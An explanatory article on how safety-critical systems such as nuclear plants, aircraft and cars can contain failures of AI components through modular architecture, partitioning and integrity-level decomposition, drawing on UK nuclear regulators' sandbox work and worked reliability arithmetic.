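# Modular architecture for safety-critical systems that contain AI: component requirements, failure containment and understanding

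## The principle and the safety engineering behind it

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, car or nuclear plant, is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers have begun to put artificial intelligence into such systems, mostly as models that learn their behaviour from data, and they can rarely show how often such a model will go wrong. In a modular architecture, which is one response to this difficulty, the designers give the AI component (the learned part and its immediate software) a stated job and rely on other parts to contain its mistakes. The safety requirement then applies to the whole system, which consists of the AI component and the equipment, conventional software, people and procedures around it.

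UK nuclear regulators gave this advice in 2023. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency had run a "regulatory sandbox", an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before anyone asks for permission to use it. Their report, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, is named after the government fund that paid for the work. The grant was £170,950, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published*. Staff from the two regulators met nuclear site operators, contractors and specialists in AI and human factors in groups of about fifteen. Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote mock safety arguments for them to criticise. The groups studied an AI system that helps to find defects in plant structures, and a robotic glovebox for handling highly radioactive material.

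The regulators' advice on modular design is a single bullet point. They write that companies should manage the risks of AI, like those of other technologies, in line with relevant good practice. They name as good practice several layers of protection and a modular design of the system containing AI. That design should have "clear AI sub-system requirements to aid system understanding" and a "whole system architecture to support effective use and protect against failure".

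The requirements help an assessor understand the system. They state what the AI component must do, how well and under which conditions, so the assessor can check the component against them and see what remains for the other parts to do. The architecture protects people by determining where the AI's output goes and what can prevent a wrong output from causing an injury.

The defect-finding application shows how much depends on the architecture. According to the figure the sandbox group used, human inspectors aided by modelling currently detect around 90% of defects. The group considered using the AI either as an adviser that recommends things for inspection or as a supervisor whose all-clear means that nobody inspects. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI detects 80% of defects and that the plant has 100.

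- With the AI as adviser, inspectors still look at everything and look again, successfully, wherever the AI raises a flag. A defect escapes only when both miss it: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 defects in 100.
- With the AI as supervisor, inspectors look only where the AI raises a flag. They find a defect only when both catch it: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so 28 escape.

Inspectors working alone would let 10 through. With the same error rate, the AI removes most of those misses as an adviser but nearly triples them as a supervisor. These figures assume that the AI and the inspectors miss defects independently, which is generous, since a faint crack is probably hard for both to see. If the AI misses every defect that the inspectors miss, the adviser arrangement lets 10 through and the supervisor arrangement 20, so the adviser arrangement is still better, but by a smaller margin.

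ONR and the Environment Agency say their findings are not formal regulatory positions, and they stress that the exercise produced no "definitive outcome for the regulation of AI". They add that two applications give a narrow view. They also acknowledge that there is little established good practice specific to AI, so the item on modular design is good practice carried over from older technologies. The sandbox tried it only on mock cases.

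According to ONR's notice of a new policy, carried in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026), "relevant good practice" is a regulatory concept without a prescribed place in law. Inspectors draw on such practice when they judge whether a company meets its legal duties, and UK nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method open. In principle, then, a company could depart from modular design if it found another way to show that its risks were low enough. ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, the benchmark its inspectors use for safety cases. It consulted on the revision over the summer of 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

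### The vocabulary of safety engineering

The 2023 advice uses terms that engineers defined long before anyone proposed using AI in a reactor. A passenger lift can illustrate most of them.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, here a cabin full of people hanging over a deep shaft. It exists even when everything works. A failure is the loss of a part's ability to do its job, for instance a brake that no longer holds the cabin. Many failures hurt nobody because something else prevents the harm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. By its definition, a system is safe when that risk is below the level society will tolerate, so no system is perfectly safe and the threshold varies by use.

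A demand is an event that requires a protective function to act. For example, lifts commonly have a device that grips the guide rails if the cabin goes too fast. Each overspeed is a demand on that device, and years may pass without one.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target, graded from 1 to 4, for how dependable a safety function must be, with matching requirements for how engineers develop and test it. The National Academies give the examples of traffic lights at a junction, which might need SIL 1, and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft, which might need SIL 4. IEC 61508, the general international standard in this area, sets a range of failure probabilities for each level. For a function that seldom has to act, SIL 1 means that it fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between one in 10,000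 and one in 100,000.

Risk depends on both the demands on a protection system and its integrity, so an AI component can make a plant more dangerous without touching its safety equipment. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a power station's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, which places more demands on the reactor's protection system. To use invented numbers, if that system fails on one demand in 10,000 and faces one demand a year, the chance of an unprotected event is about 1 in 10,000 per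 year. With four demands a year, the chance rises to about 4 in 10,000, even though the protection system is as reliable as before.

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that the loss of one does not lead straight to harm. A lift has more than one rope, a brake, the device that grips the rails, and buffers at the bottom of the shaft. The three nuclear regulators describe the aim as a design in which no single layer, however robust, is "exclusively relied upon". The layers need to be independent because two layers that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 only if nothing can disable both at once.

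A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the lift, the claim might be that the cabin will not fall while it carries its rated load. The argument lists the ways the cabin could fall and what would stop it in each case, and the evidence includes strength calculations, load tests and inspection records. In ONR's second AI sandbox, in 2025 and 2026, the participants built their mock safety cases on three claims: the system's requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes this structure as adapted from the one that nuclear safety cases already use. The second and third claims cannot be made without written requirements for the AI component.

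A learning algorithm produces a trained model by working through examples. For an email spam filter, people label old messages as spam or not spam, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model then sorts messages that nobody has labelled.

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and an assessor can compare those rules with a specification line by line. A trained model has no such specification. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training on data, so nobody can rely on it for inputs unlike that data, and current methods are poor at recognising such inputs. A model can also give a wrong answer while every part of it works as built, which does not fit the ordinary meaning of "failure" well.

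The National Academies illustrate the resulting gap with ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They describe a 5% error rate on it as excellent performance, whereas established methods allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below one in a billion. At face value, the two figures differ by a factor of 50 million. The comparison is loose, because the 5% is a share of images, engineers normally count failures of critical equipment per hour of operation, and a mislabelled image need not hurt anyone. Still, a thousandfold improvement in the model would leave a factor of 50,000. The National Academies judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

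### The 2024 paper on architecture

If the model cannot be made dependable enough, the system around it has to make up the shortfall. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC discuss this idea at more length than the 2023 bullet point did, in a section on AI architecture, by which they mean the way AI may interact with the wider system. They state in a disclaimer that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three agencies, and that any future rules would go through each agency's usual process. Inspectors therefore cannot enforce it, and companies gain no formal approval by following it.

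The regulators begin with system boundaries, which fix what the AI system may receive from the plant and what it may send back. They suggest that conventional equipment could limit these inputs and outputs, so that engineers place their trust "in the wider system architecture rather than the AI component itself". For example, an AI component might propose a setting for a valve, and a simple limiter might let through only settings between 40% and 60% open. If every setting in that range is safe, no unsafe setting can reach the valve, whatever the component calculates. Engineers have to establish by ordinary analysis that the range is safe, since a range that is safe at full power may be wrong during a shutdown.

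Their second topic is monitoring both the AI system (its accuracy, error rates and signs of tampering) and the physical plant. They observe that boundaries reduce what engineers need to monitor. In the valve example, engineers don't have to watch for a setting of 95% and can focus on settings that are permitted but unsuitable.

By modularization, the regulators mean dividing the AI system itself into smaller independent modules, each with a well-defined function, whereas the 2023 wording concerns the design of the system around the AI. They expect this division to let engineers confine an error to the module where it arose and trace its cause more easily. They warn that large monolithic models may be hard to examine or diagnose. These benefits depend on the modules being independent, and the regulators offer no method for showing that they are.

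They are more cautious about reuse, which is usually an attraction of modular design. Their example is a computer vision module that detects fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. An operator might want to install the same module in a room full of safety equipment, but the lighting, layout and likely kinds of fire may all differ from those in the training data. ONR and the Environment Agency had taken a similar position in 2023, saying that an operator who moves a model to a new phase of operation should presume the old training data is inadequate until someone demonstrates otherwise. A learned module can therefore need new evidence in each new place, even if its interface and code stay the same.

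In their later discussion of documentation, the regulators write that nobody yet has a method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. Without one, engineers can hardly assign the component any level of integrity, so that integrity "may have to be derived from the architecture". The sandbox group had reached much the same view a year earlier and recommended setting the component's failure probability to 1 where the consequences are serious.

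The regulators still expect engineers to consider what goes on inside the AI. Its failures may spread through a plant in unexpected ways, so engineers need to know how it can fail before they claim that a safeguard will catch the failure, and that safeguard must be independent and reliable enough for the job. The 2023 bullet point lists understanding and protection side by side, and the two depend on each other. Architecture may not be enough where the consequences of failure are very high, or where no conventional technology could prevent them. The regulators think the use of AI in these cases may be very challenging to justify.

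All of this is expert judgement, cautiously worded ("may benefit", "potentially beneficial"), and the regulators support it with hypothetical examples. There is hardly enough operating experience to settle the matter. In 2026, ONR still found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions.

Adelard, the consultancy from the first sandbox, has since tried to identify where the approach should work best. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned, sorts AI systems partly by whether the wider system can bound their failures. A component is a comparatively good candidate if it has limited control, hard limits on its output and conventional monitors that catch most of its errors. Plausible but wrong answers are harder to handle, because neither a simple monitor nor a human operator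 may detect them. For a safety-critical function, Adelard rates deployment risk as medium if failures are detectable and high if they are not.

Adelard lists how much risk the monitors and limits remove as a question for further research. It considers current AI standards too immature to provide a solid basis for assessment, and it places the UK nuclear industry early in the first of three phases of work, which is to identify gaps.

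## Assuming that the AI component will fail

The 2023 sandbox group responded to the unknown failure rate by assuming the worst and setting the AI component's probability of failure to 1. The advice applies wherever a failure could have significant consequences for safety, security or the environment. ONR and the Environment Agency intended it as a stopgap until engineers have techniques for assessing the uncertainty in AI. The argument has four steps:

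1. No accepted method gives a failure probability for an AI component.
2. Testing alone cannot supply one at the levels that serious hazards call for.
3. Where the consequences are serious, engineers should therefore set the probability to 1.
4. Safety then has to come from the rest of the system.

The first two steps are claims about engineering and statistics. Setting the probability of failure to 1 is a policy, because the probability is unknown and could have any value. The policy is appealing because 1 is the highest possible probability, so nobody has to argue that it is cautious enough.

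### Why no accepted figure exists

Engineers have good failure rates for equipment that wears out, such as relays, because a manufacturer can count failures among thousands of identical units in service. Conventional software doesn't wear out but fails when an input triggers a mistake in the specification or the code, so engineers build confidence in it mainly by looking for mistakes.

Under UK nuclear policy, such software should have two kinds of support, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned together with the route map. "Production excellence" is evidence that the developers followed good practice at every stage. "Independent confidence building measures" are a separate, thorough examination of the finished product.

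Both kinds of support are much weaker for a trained model. Good software development practice relies on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, which reviewers cannot do for behaviour learned from data. Independent examiners can still analyse the ordinary code that runs the model, for example to prove that this code will not crash, but they can do little more with the model itself than feed it inputs and look at the outputs. Some models attach a confidence score to each answer, but Adelard finds little evidence of how such scores relate to the probability that the answer is right, and advises against basing reliability calculations on them.

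It can also be hard to decide which outputs are failures. For example, a requirement to identify people in an image does not specify what the model should do with a reflection or a life-size poster. Engineers cannot measure a failure rate until they agree on what counts as a failure.

Adelard concludes that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software. Its route map leaves the frequency of failures out of the risk table because engineers would struggle to estimate, for instance, how often a model will meet inputs unlike its training data and fail, and because further training may change that frequency. The sandbox group had already noted that earlier attempts to assign a safety integrity level to AI had failed, and it feared that reliability numbers for AI could encourage the wrong behaviour.

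### What testing can and cannot show

Testers can ignore how a component works and simply count its failures. Suppose that it fails with the same probability p on every trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the testers ask how large p could be before such a run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the upper limit on p is the value for which:

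(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and the limit is:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the component fails at most about once in 100 trials. Claiming a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A component with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trials without failing, so 10,000 trials are too few. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 47,000. If the developers then correct the component, the count restarts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different component.

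For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials, and the limit on the failure rate becomes 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing that the rate is at most one billionth per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 340,000 years for one unit or 34 years for 10,000 units.

Researchers established this limit for conventional software decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that measuring the reliability of the most critical software would take impractical amounts of testing. It also concluded that models that extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults do not avoid the problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that an assessor who starts with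 no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for a year without failure, can give only about even odds that it will run for another year without failure. The paper judged that other evidence, such as good development practice, helps but is not enough to establish the reliability these systems need.

This work was about programs that people can read. Such programs have still been used in aircraft and power stations because engineers accepted careful development and inspection as evidence for claims that testing could not establish. A trained model has far less of that evidence, so its safety case depends more heavily on testing.

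The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, and AI components make both conditions hard to meet. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but each is nearly identical to the one before, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Testers of conventional software often save effort by testing the extremes of a range and relying on predictable behaviour in between. Adelard warns that trained models can go wrong far from any boundary a tester would think to check. It adds that in most applications a person has to supply or judge the right answer for each test case, which makes very large test programmes expensive.

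A test result can stop being valid when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a vision component fails once in a million movements in good light and once in 100 in dim light. If one movement in 1,000 happens in dim light, the overall failure probability is about 1 in 90,000, and the component has a better than 70% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If a lamp then ages and half of all movements happen in dim light, the component fails about once in 200 movements.

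Retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour on any input, whereas engineers can usually work out which functions an update to conventional software affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Adelard points out that even reordering the same training data can produce a significantly different model, so it expects almost any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation. If validation takes 30,000 trials, a company that runs 1,000 a day and retrains every month would finish testing each model just as the next one arrived.

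### The robotic glovebox

In the sandbox example, technicians process highly radioactive material by hand in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves fixed into its wall, and the company wants robotic arms to take over. In one version the group considered, a person steers the arms remotely and the AI pushes back through the controls when it predicts a collision. In the other, the AI carries out whole tasks under remote supervision. The main hazards are a leak and danger to the operator, and an arm that can do useful work with tools may also be able to break the glovebox wall.

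Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arms make 1,000 movements a year in which a mistake could break the wall, and that the company's target is at most one breach in 10,000 years. A force limiter cuts power to an arm that pushes too hard. The number of breaches per year is then:

hazardous movements per year × chance that the AI fails × chance that the limiter fails when needed

The target allows 0.0001 breaches a year. How good the limiter must be depends on what the designers assume about the AI.

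| Assumption about the AI | Demands on the limiter per year | Permitted failures of the limiter | Clean trials needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails on every hazardous movement | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million demands | about 30 million |
| It fails on 1 hazardous movement in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 |

If the designers assume that the AI will fail, the limiter's failure probability must be 1,000 times lower. Testing the limiter to that stricter figure would take 82 years at 1,000 trials a day. However, the designers no longer have to show that the AI and the limiter fail independently. The second row assumes this independence, which a shared force sensor could prevent. Only the limiter's own failure probability matters, but it must hold for the movements that a faulty AI would make.

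Since no one will run 30 million trials, the designers have a strong reason to change the other terms. They could rearrange the work so that only 10 movements a year could reach the wall with dangerous force. The system could then meet the target even if the limiter failed once in 100,000 demands. Or they could make the wall so strong that no movement can break it, and then the target would no longer depend on the limiter.

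The sandbox group identified the key engineering change for autonomous operation as replacing the glovebox with a containment that withstands any force engineers can postulate the arm exerting in a fault. It also discussed weaker arms and layouts in which an arm cannot hit the containment. This order of preference follows the "hierarchy of control", which the regulators list as good practice alongside modular design. Under the hierarchy, designers remove the hazard if possible, then add engineered protection, and rely on procedures only after that.

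A stronger containment also changes what the company has to prove. Suppose that the arm can exert at most 500 newtons whatever its controller does, and that the wall can withstand 1,500 newtons at its weakest point (both figures are again invented). Apart from fatigue, repeated pushes do not weaken the wall. A breach now requires a wall weakened by something like a bad weld or an ageing seal. If the AI pushed against the wall all year, meeting the target would require the probability that the wall falls below the necessary strength to be at most 1 in 10,000 each year. That is still demanding, but structural engineers can support it with calculations, load tests and inspections. Their evidence remains valid if the model is retrained, but not if the company installs a stronger motor or a sharp tool that concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

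The wall protects against only one hazard. Participants also asked whether the robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance such as water that slows neutrons. Either could make a nuclear chain reaction more likely, and a thick wall would not prevent it. Designers therefore have to assume failure separately for each hazard and consider the AI output that would make that hazard worst. An arm that freezes has also failed, and although it breaks nothing, somebody may have to go near the radioactive material to free it.

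### What the rest of the system has to show

If engineers give the AI component no credit for safety, the safety case has to concentrate on everything around it. Adelard uses the term "AI-modulated system" for the equipment, software and people whose joint behaviour the AI influences. It avoids the more common "AI-enabled", which suggests a benefit before anyone has demonstrated one. The term also covers work done before the system operates, such as choosing the data and training the model. These activities largely determine how the model behaves, so a hazard analysis that begins with the finished component would miss some causes of failure.

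Adelard puts the starting point more mildly than the sandbox group did, writing that AI components "will sometimes fail". It then offers three claims on which a company could base its case, and expects most systems to need a mixture:

- The system can tolerate the failure. Whatever the AI puts out, no hazard follows.
- The failure could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, including people, prevent it.
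- The failure could cause a hazard, but the AI prevents or reduces more serious risks.

The reinforced glovebox is an example of tolerance. To claim tolerance, engineers must know the complete range of the AI's outputs and show that all of them are safe, so the claim is usually limited to simple outputs or physically confined machines. Prevention by other parts relies on monitors and on people who can step in, and this protection must be good enough for how often the AI will trigger it.

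A high failure rate can be acceptable if someone can check the results before using them. Adelard gives the example of an AI system that searches for an optimal engineering design. The system may produce many bad designs, provided that the evaluation reliably picks out the good one.

### Does the assumption waste good evidence?

A developer might object that, in the glovebox table, a component that has made a million movements without an error gets the same treatment as an untrained one. The company then pays for protection it may not need, or gives up on the robot and leaves technicians exposed to radiation. Assuming failure also appears to give developers no reason to improve their models.

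UK safety law expects companies to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking further measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adelard notes that if a system can tolerate any output within fixed limits, a random number generator would be just as safe as an AI component. A company therefore has to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative, which requires evidence that the AI performs well. This evidence also matters for indirect risks, such as the strain on other equipment when an AI component keeps raising false alarms.

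Companies might also get some credit for modest reliability claims about the AI component. About 30 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10, which in the glovebox would relax the limiter's target from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million. The trials would be cheap, but the company would still have to show that they represent real use. The sandbox group similarly suggested that robots' record over many hours of industrial operation might help to support claims of lower reliability.

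Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011) set out a more general method, conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor fully describes their beliefs about the failure probability before testing, then updates them with the results. Few assessors can honestly give so much detail. The conservative version requires only one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this component fails at most once in 100,000 demands". The assessor then uses whichever set of beliefs fits that statement and gives the worst answer.

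Before any testing, the worst case is that the remaining 10% of belief falls on a component that always fails, which makes the chance of failure on the next demand about 1 in 10. A single test would expose such a component. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is a component that fails about once in 1,000 demands, since that is often enough to matter but the component could still have passed them all. The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand for three assessors.

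| Confidence, before testing, that the component fails at most once in 100,000 demands | Worst case before testing | Worst case after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 3,500 |
| none | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the sandbox group's figure. An assessor who will vouch for nothing in advance could be certain that the component nearly always fails, and successful tests cannot change a belief held with certainty. The method therefore lets evidence count only if somebody can justify some initial confidence. That is much harder for a trained model than for conventional software, and the tests still have to be independent, representative and run on the model that the company will use. Adelard lists the effect of such doubt on safety claims as a subject for further research.

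Assuming a failure probability of 1 also leaves out a risk when a person is part of the protection. A supervisor would stay alert if the AI failed on every movement, but may stop watching closely if it fails once in 10,000 movements, and so miss the failure. Engineers who assume constant failure in their calculation shouldn't also assume that the supervisor will be as alert as if the AI were constantly failing.

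### Functions that have no other protection

The other objection concerns tasks that only AI can do. Suppose a system listens for signs of a leak too faint for conventional instruments. If it stays silent during a leak, a limiter can't help, because silence is a permitted output. More generally, Adelard observes that if a conventional system could work out the right answer, the company would be expected to use that system instead. Taken strictly, the assumption could therefore rule out AI where it has most to offer.

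The harm from an AI failure depends on whether the plant relies on the AI or only benefits from it. If the company adds the leak detector without removing anything, the plant is about as safe as before even if the detector always fails. The same distinction applies to the defect-finding system from the first sandbox exercise. If that system detects nothing, 10 defects in 100 escape when it advises the inspectors, the same as without it, but all 100 escape when it decides where they look.

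A protective device also only has to determine what is safe, which is often simpler than determining what is correct. For example, a barrier can keep a vehicle out of an area without any information about the route it should take. Adelard concedes that restricting the AI in this way may remove some of the benefit. It also doesn't help when the AI fails to act.

For the risk that remains, a company could argue that the AI prevents more harm than it causes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC apply this reasoning to the glovebox, where the risk that the AI damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that operators avoid. But weighing the harm prevented against the harm caused may require the AI's failure probability, which nobody can supply. The three regulators also advise designers to plan how to recover from failures.

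Some invented figures show when it does. Suppose that the robot makes 1,000 movements a year and saves the technicians 100 units of harm.

- If each failure causes 0.01 units, then even 1,000 failures cause only 10. The robot is worth having with the probability set to 1.
- If each failure causes 1 unit, the robot breaks even at 100 failures a year, so the company must show that it fails on fewer than 1 movement in 10. About 30 clean trials would do.
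- If each failure causes 1,000 units, the break-even point is 1 movement in 10,000, and the company needs about 30,000 clean trials on an unchanged model in unchanged conditions.

Beyond that, the number of trials soon becomes impractical. Adelard reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. If a failure, or recovering from it, is far more hazardous than the task the AI takes over, the required confidence is probably unachievable. Adelard divides its route map into four categories and puts safety-critical AI that companies would justify by its benefits in the last, proposing to start with simpler and less critical systems. There, it expects restrictions on how developers build and use the AI, possibly including a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision. It recognises that these restrictions could become so tight that the AI offers no advantage over conventional equipment.

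## Drawing the boundary around the AI component

Engineers who assume that an AI component will fail must also work out what its failure can affect. Suppose the component shares a computer with the limiter meant to contain it. If the component can overwrite the limiter's memory or keep the processor busy, one fault can disable both. The component therefore needs a boundary, and engineers need to know what can still cross it.

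### Two meanings of "modular"

The nuclear regulators' 2023 and 2024 papers used "modular" in different senses. One is enclosing the AI in one module of a larger system, and the other is splitting the AI into smaller models that each do one job. A system can have either feature without the other.

A draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, groups a machine learning model with the data processing around it and calls the unit a "machine learning constituent". *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* describes such a unit for a hypothetical tanker aircraft that refuels other aircraft in flight. The unit finds the receiving aircraft in camera images. Conventional code shrinks each image to the size that a neural network requires, the network draws a box around the aircraft, and more conventional code converts the box back to the coordinates of the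 original image. The unit outputs the box, the aircraft type and a confidence score.

Enclosing the network makes it possible to contain its failures, because the rest of the refuelling system receives only a few outputs in a known format. Engineers can check those outputs and prepare for wrong ones without analysing the network.

Splitting the AI component into several models mainly helps with diagnosis. Suppose the team uses one model to find the aircraft and draw a box around it, another to identify its type and a third to estimate its distance. Testers can measure each model separately, and when the distance is wrong, they can check whether the box was already wrong. But splitting doesn't by itself stop errors from spreading. If the first model draws a box around a cloud, the distance model will estimate the distance to the cloud.

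Errors can also build up along a chain of models. If three models are each correct 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final result wrong, the chain is correct about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). For the chain to reach 99%, each model would have to be correct about 99.67% of the time. A real chain may do better, because smaller tasks may be easier to learn and later models can sometimes tolerate earlier mistakes.

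### Partitioning a shared computer

The simplest way to isolate a function is to give it its own computer. Aircraft designers long did this for functions such as the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rushby (1999) calls this a "federated" architecture. The functions share little, so a fault in one tends not to spread to the others. However, a large airliner could need as many as 50 processors for its major functions, which add weight, use power and need maintenance.

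Integrated modular avionics saves much of this hardware by running many functions on one shared computer system. But a faulty function can then take processor time that other functions need or corrupt their memory. According to Rushby, the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

Partitioning restores the lost separation. A partition is a boundary that stops a fault in one part from disturbing another except through the interface, meaning the defined inputs and outputs. Rushby's "Gold Standard" is that faults should stay as well contained as if every partition had its own processor, its own peripherals and dedicated lines to the others. He divides this into two requirements:

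- Spatial partitioning: software in one partition cannot change another partition's software or private data, whether in memory or in transit, and cannot command its private devices.
- Temporal partitioning: software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources. This covers how well a resource performs as well as when, how often and for how long the other partition can use it.

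To keep components separate in memory, a hardware unit checks each access against a table of permitted addresses. Only the kernel, a small trusted core of the operating system, can change the table. If the AI component tries to write to the limiter's memory, the hardware blocks the write.

The kernel can separate partitions in time by giving each one a fixed slot, say 20 milliseconds in every 100. It sets a timer before handing over the processor and takes the processor back when the timer runs out. If the network gets stuck in a loop, it produces no result, but the limiter still runs on schedule.

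Neural networks make this harder because they often run on accelerators, specialised chips that may read and write memory directly. Rushby warns that devices with direct memory access can bypass the checking unit and slow another partition's access to memory. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that publishes a common software architecture for cars, cautions that on some chips the unit controls only its own processor core, so engineers have to restrict the accelerator separately. Rushby suggests cutting or hard-wiring some of a device's address lines so that the device can physically reach only the memory of the partition that manages it.

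Partitioning has to be at least as dependable as the most critical function that relies on it. It doesn't protect against failure of the shared processor, so designers use duplicate hardware for that. Partitioning lets engineers develop and certify the limiter while the AI's partition is empty or contains a simple stand-in. The limiter's timing and memory should behave the same once the real network is installed and after each retraining.

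Rushby saw a problem with requiring one partition to leave another unaffected. Most functions exist to send data to others, so some effects are intended. Partitioning has to allow these effects, so the AI's mistakes can still reach other partitions in the data it sends.

### A wrong value, delivered on time

The car industry calls its version of this separation "freedom from interference". The term comes from ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. As AUTOSAR explains, developers who put software of different levels on one controller can either develop all of it to the highest level or ensure that the less critical software does not interfere with the more critical.

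The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. Haworth (2017) quotes this definition in *A question about ISO26262*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. A cascading failure occurs when one element's failure causes another to fail. The standard groups the faults to consider under memory, timing, execution and exchange of information.

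AUTOSAR's measures for the last group deal with faults on the communication link: messages that get lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted or sent to the wrong place. The sender attaches a counter and a checksum, a number computed from the contents. The receiver recomputes the checksum and rejects the message if the two differ. If an AI component sends a wrong number, the message still passes this check because the checksum was computed from that wrong number.

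The refuelling module can illustrate this result, with invented figures. The camera's images are 1,920 pixels wide and the network takes images 640 pixels wide, so the final step multiplies the network's coordinates by 3. An update then replaces the network with one that takes images 960 pixels wide, but nobody changes the multiplier to 2. An aircraft in the centre of the original image, at pixel 960, is at pixel 480 in the resized image. The network locates it correctly, but the final step reports it at 3 × 480 = 1,440, halfway from the centre to the right-hand edge of the original image.

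The refuelling boom goes to the wrong place even though no software has accessed another partition's memory or missed a deadline. The message comes from the right sender with a valid checksum, and 1,440 is a permitted coordinate. The controller that steers the boom does what its specification requires with that input, so arguably it has not failed and there is no cascading failure.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five ways a function can go wrong: it can deliver nothing, deliver something when it should not, deliver too early, deliver too late, or deliver the wrong value. Partitioning stops all five from damaging another partition's memory or taking its processor time. Timing checks can catch late delivery, but only a check based on what the value means can catch a wrong value, and a simple range check would have accepted 1,440.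 Rushby therefore requires the receiving partition to assume that the sender may write arbitrary data into a shared buffer at any time, and engineers must verify the receiver on that assumption.

### Dividing integrity levels among the parts

A boundary between the parts lets engineers give them different dependability targets. Rushby points out that without one, a fault in minor software could make a critical function fail, so the minor software needs the same costly assurance as the critical function. That discourages designers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests.

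ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of ISO 26262, also lets developers divide one requirement between redundant elements, which is called ASIL decomposition. "QM" (quality management) means ordinary good development practice is enough.

| Level of the original requirement | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
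| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels in each decomposition add up to the original level. This sum is a way to remember the table and has no basis in probability. The levels mostly govern how rigorously developers work, and decomposition doesn't change the numerical targets for random hardware failures.

The most useful division usually assigns QM to the AI component. Suppose a car must not brake hard on a clear motorway, and this requirement has level D. A neural network requests braking, and a conventional limiter caps how hard and how long the car brakes unless a separate radar confirms an obstacle. The network can be QM if the limiter and radar meet level D. If the requirement were divided into B + B instead, the developers would have to show that the network meets level B. The UK sandbox group found that attempts to assign integrity levels to AI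 have not gone well.

The division applies to one requirement at a time. The limiter does nothing when the network fails to brake for a pedestrian, so the requirement to brake for pedestrians needs another element that can apply the brakes itself.

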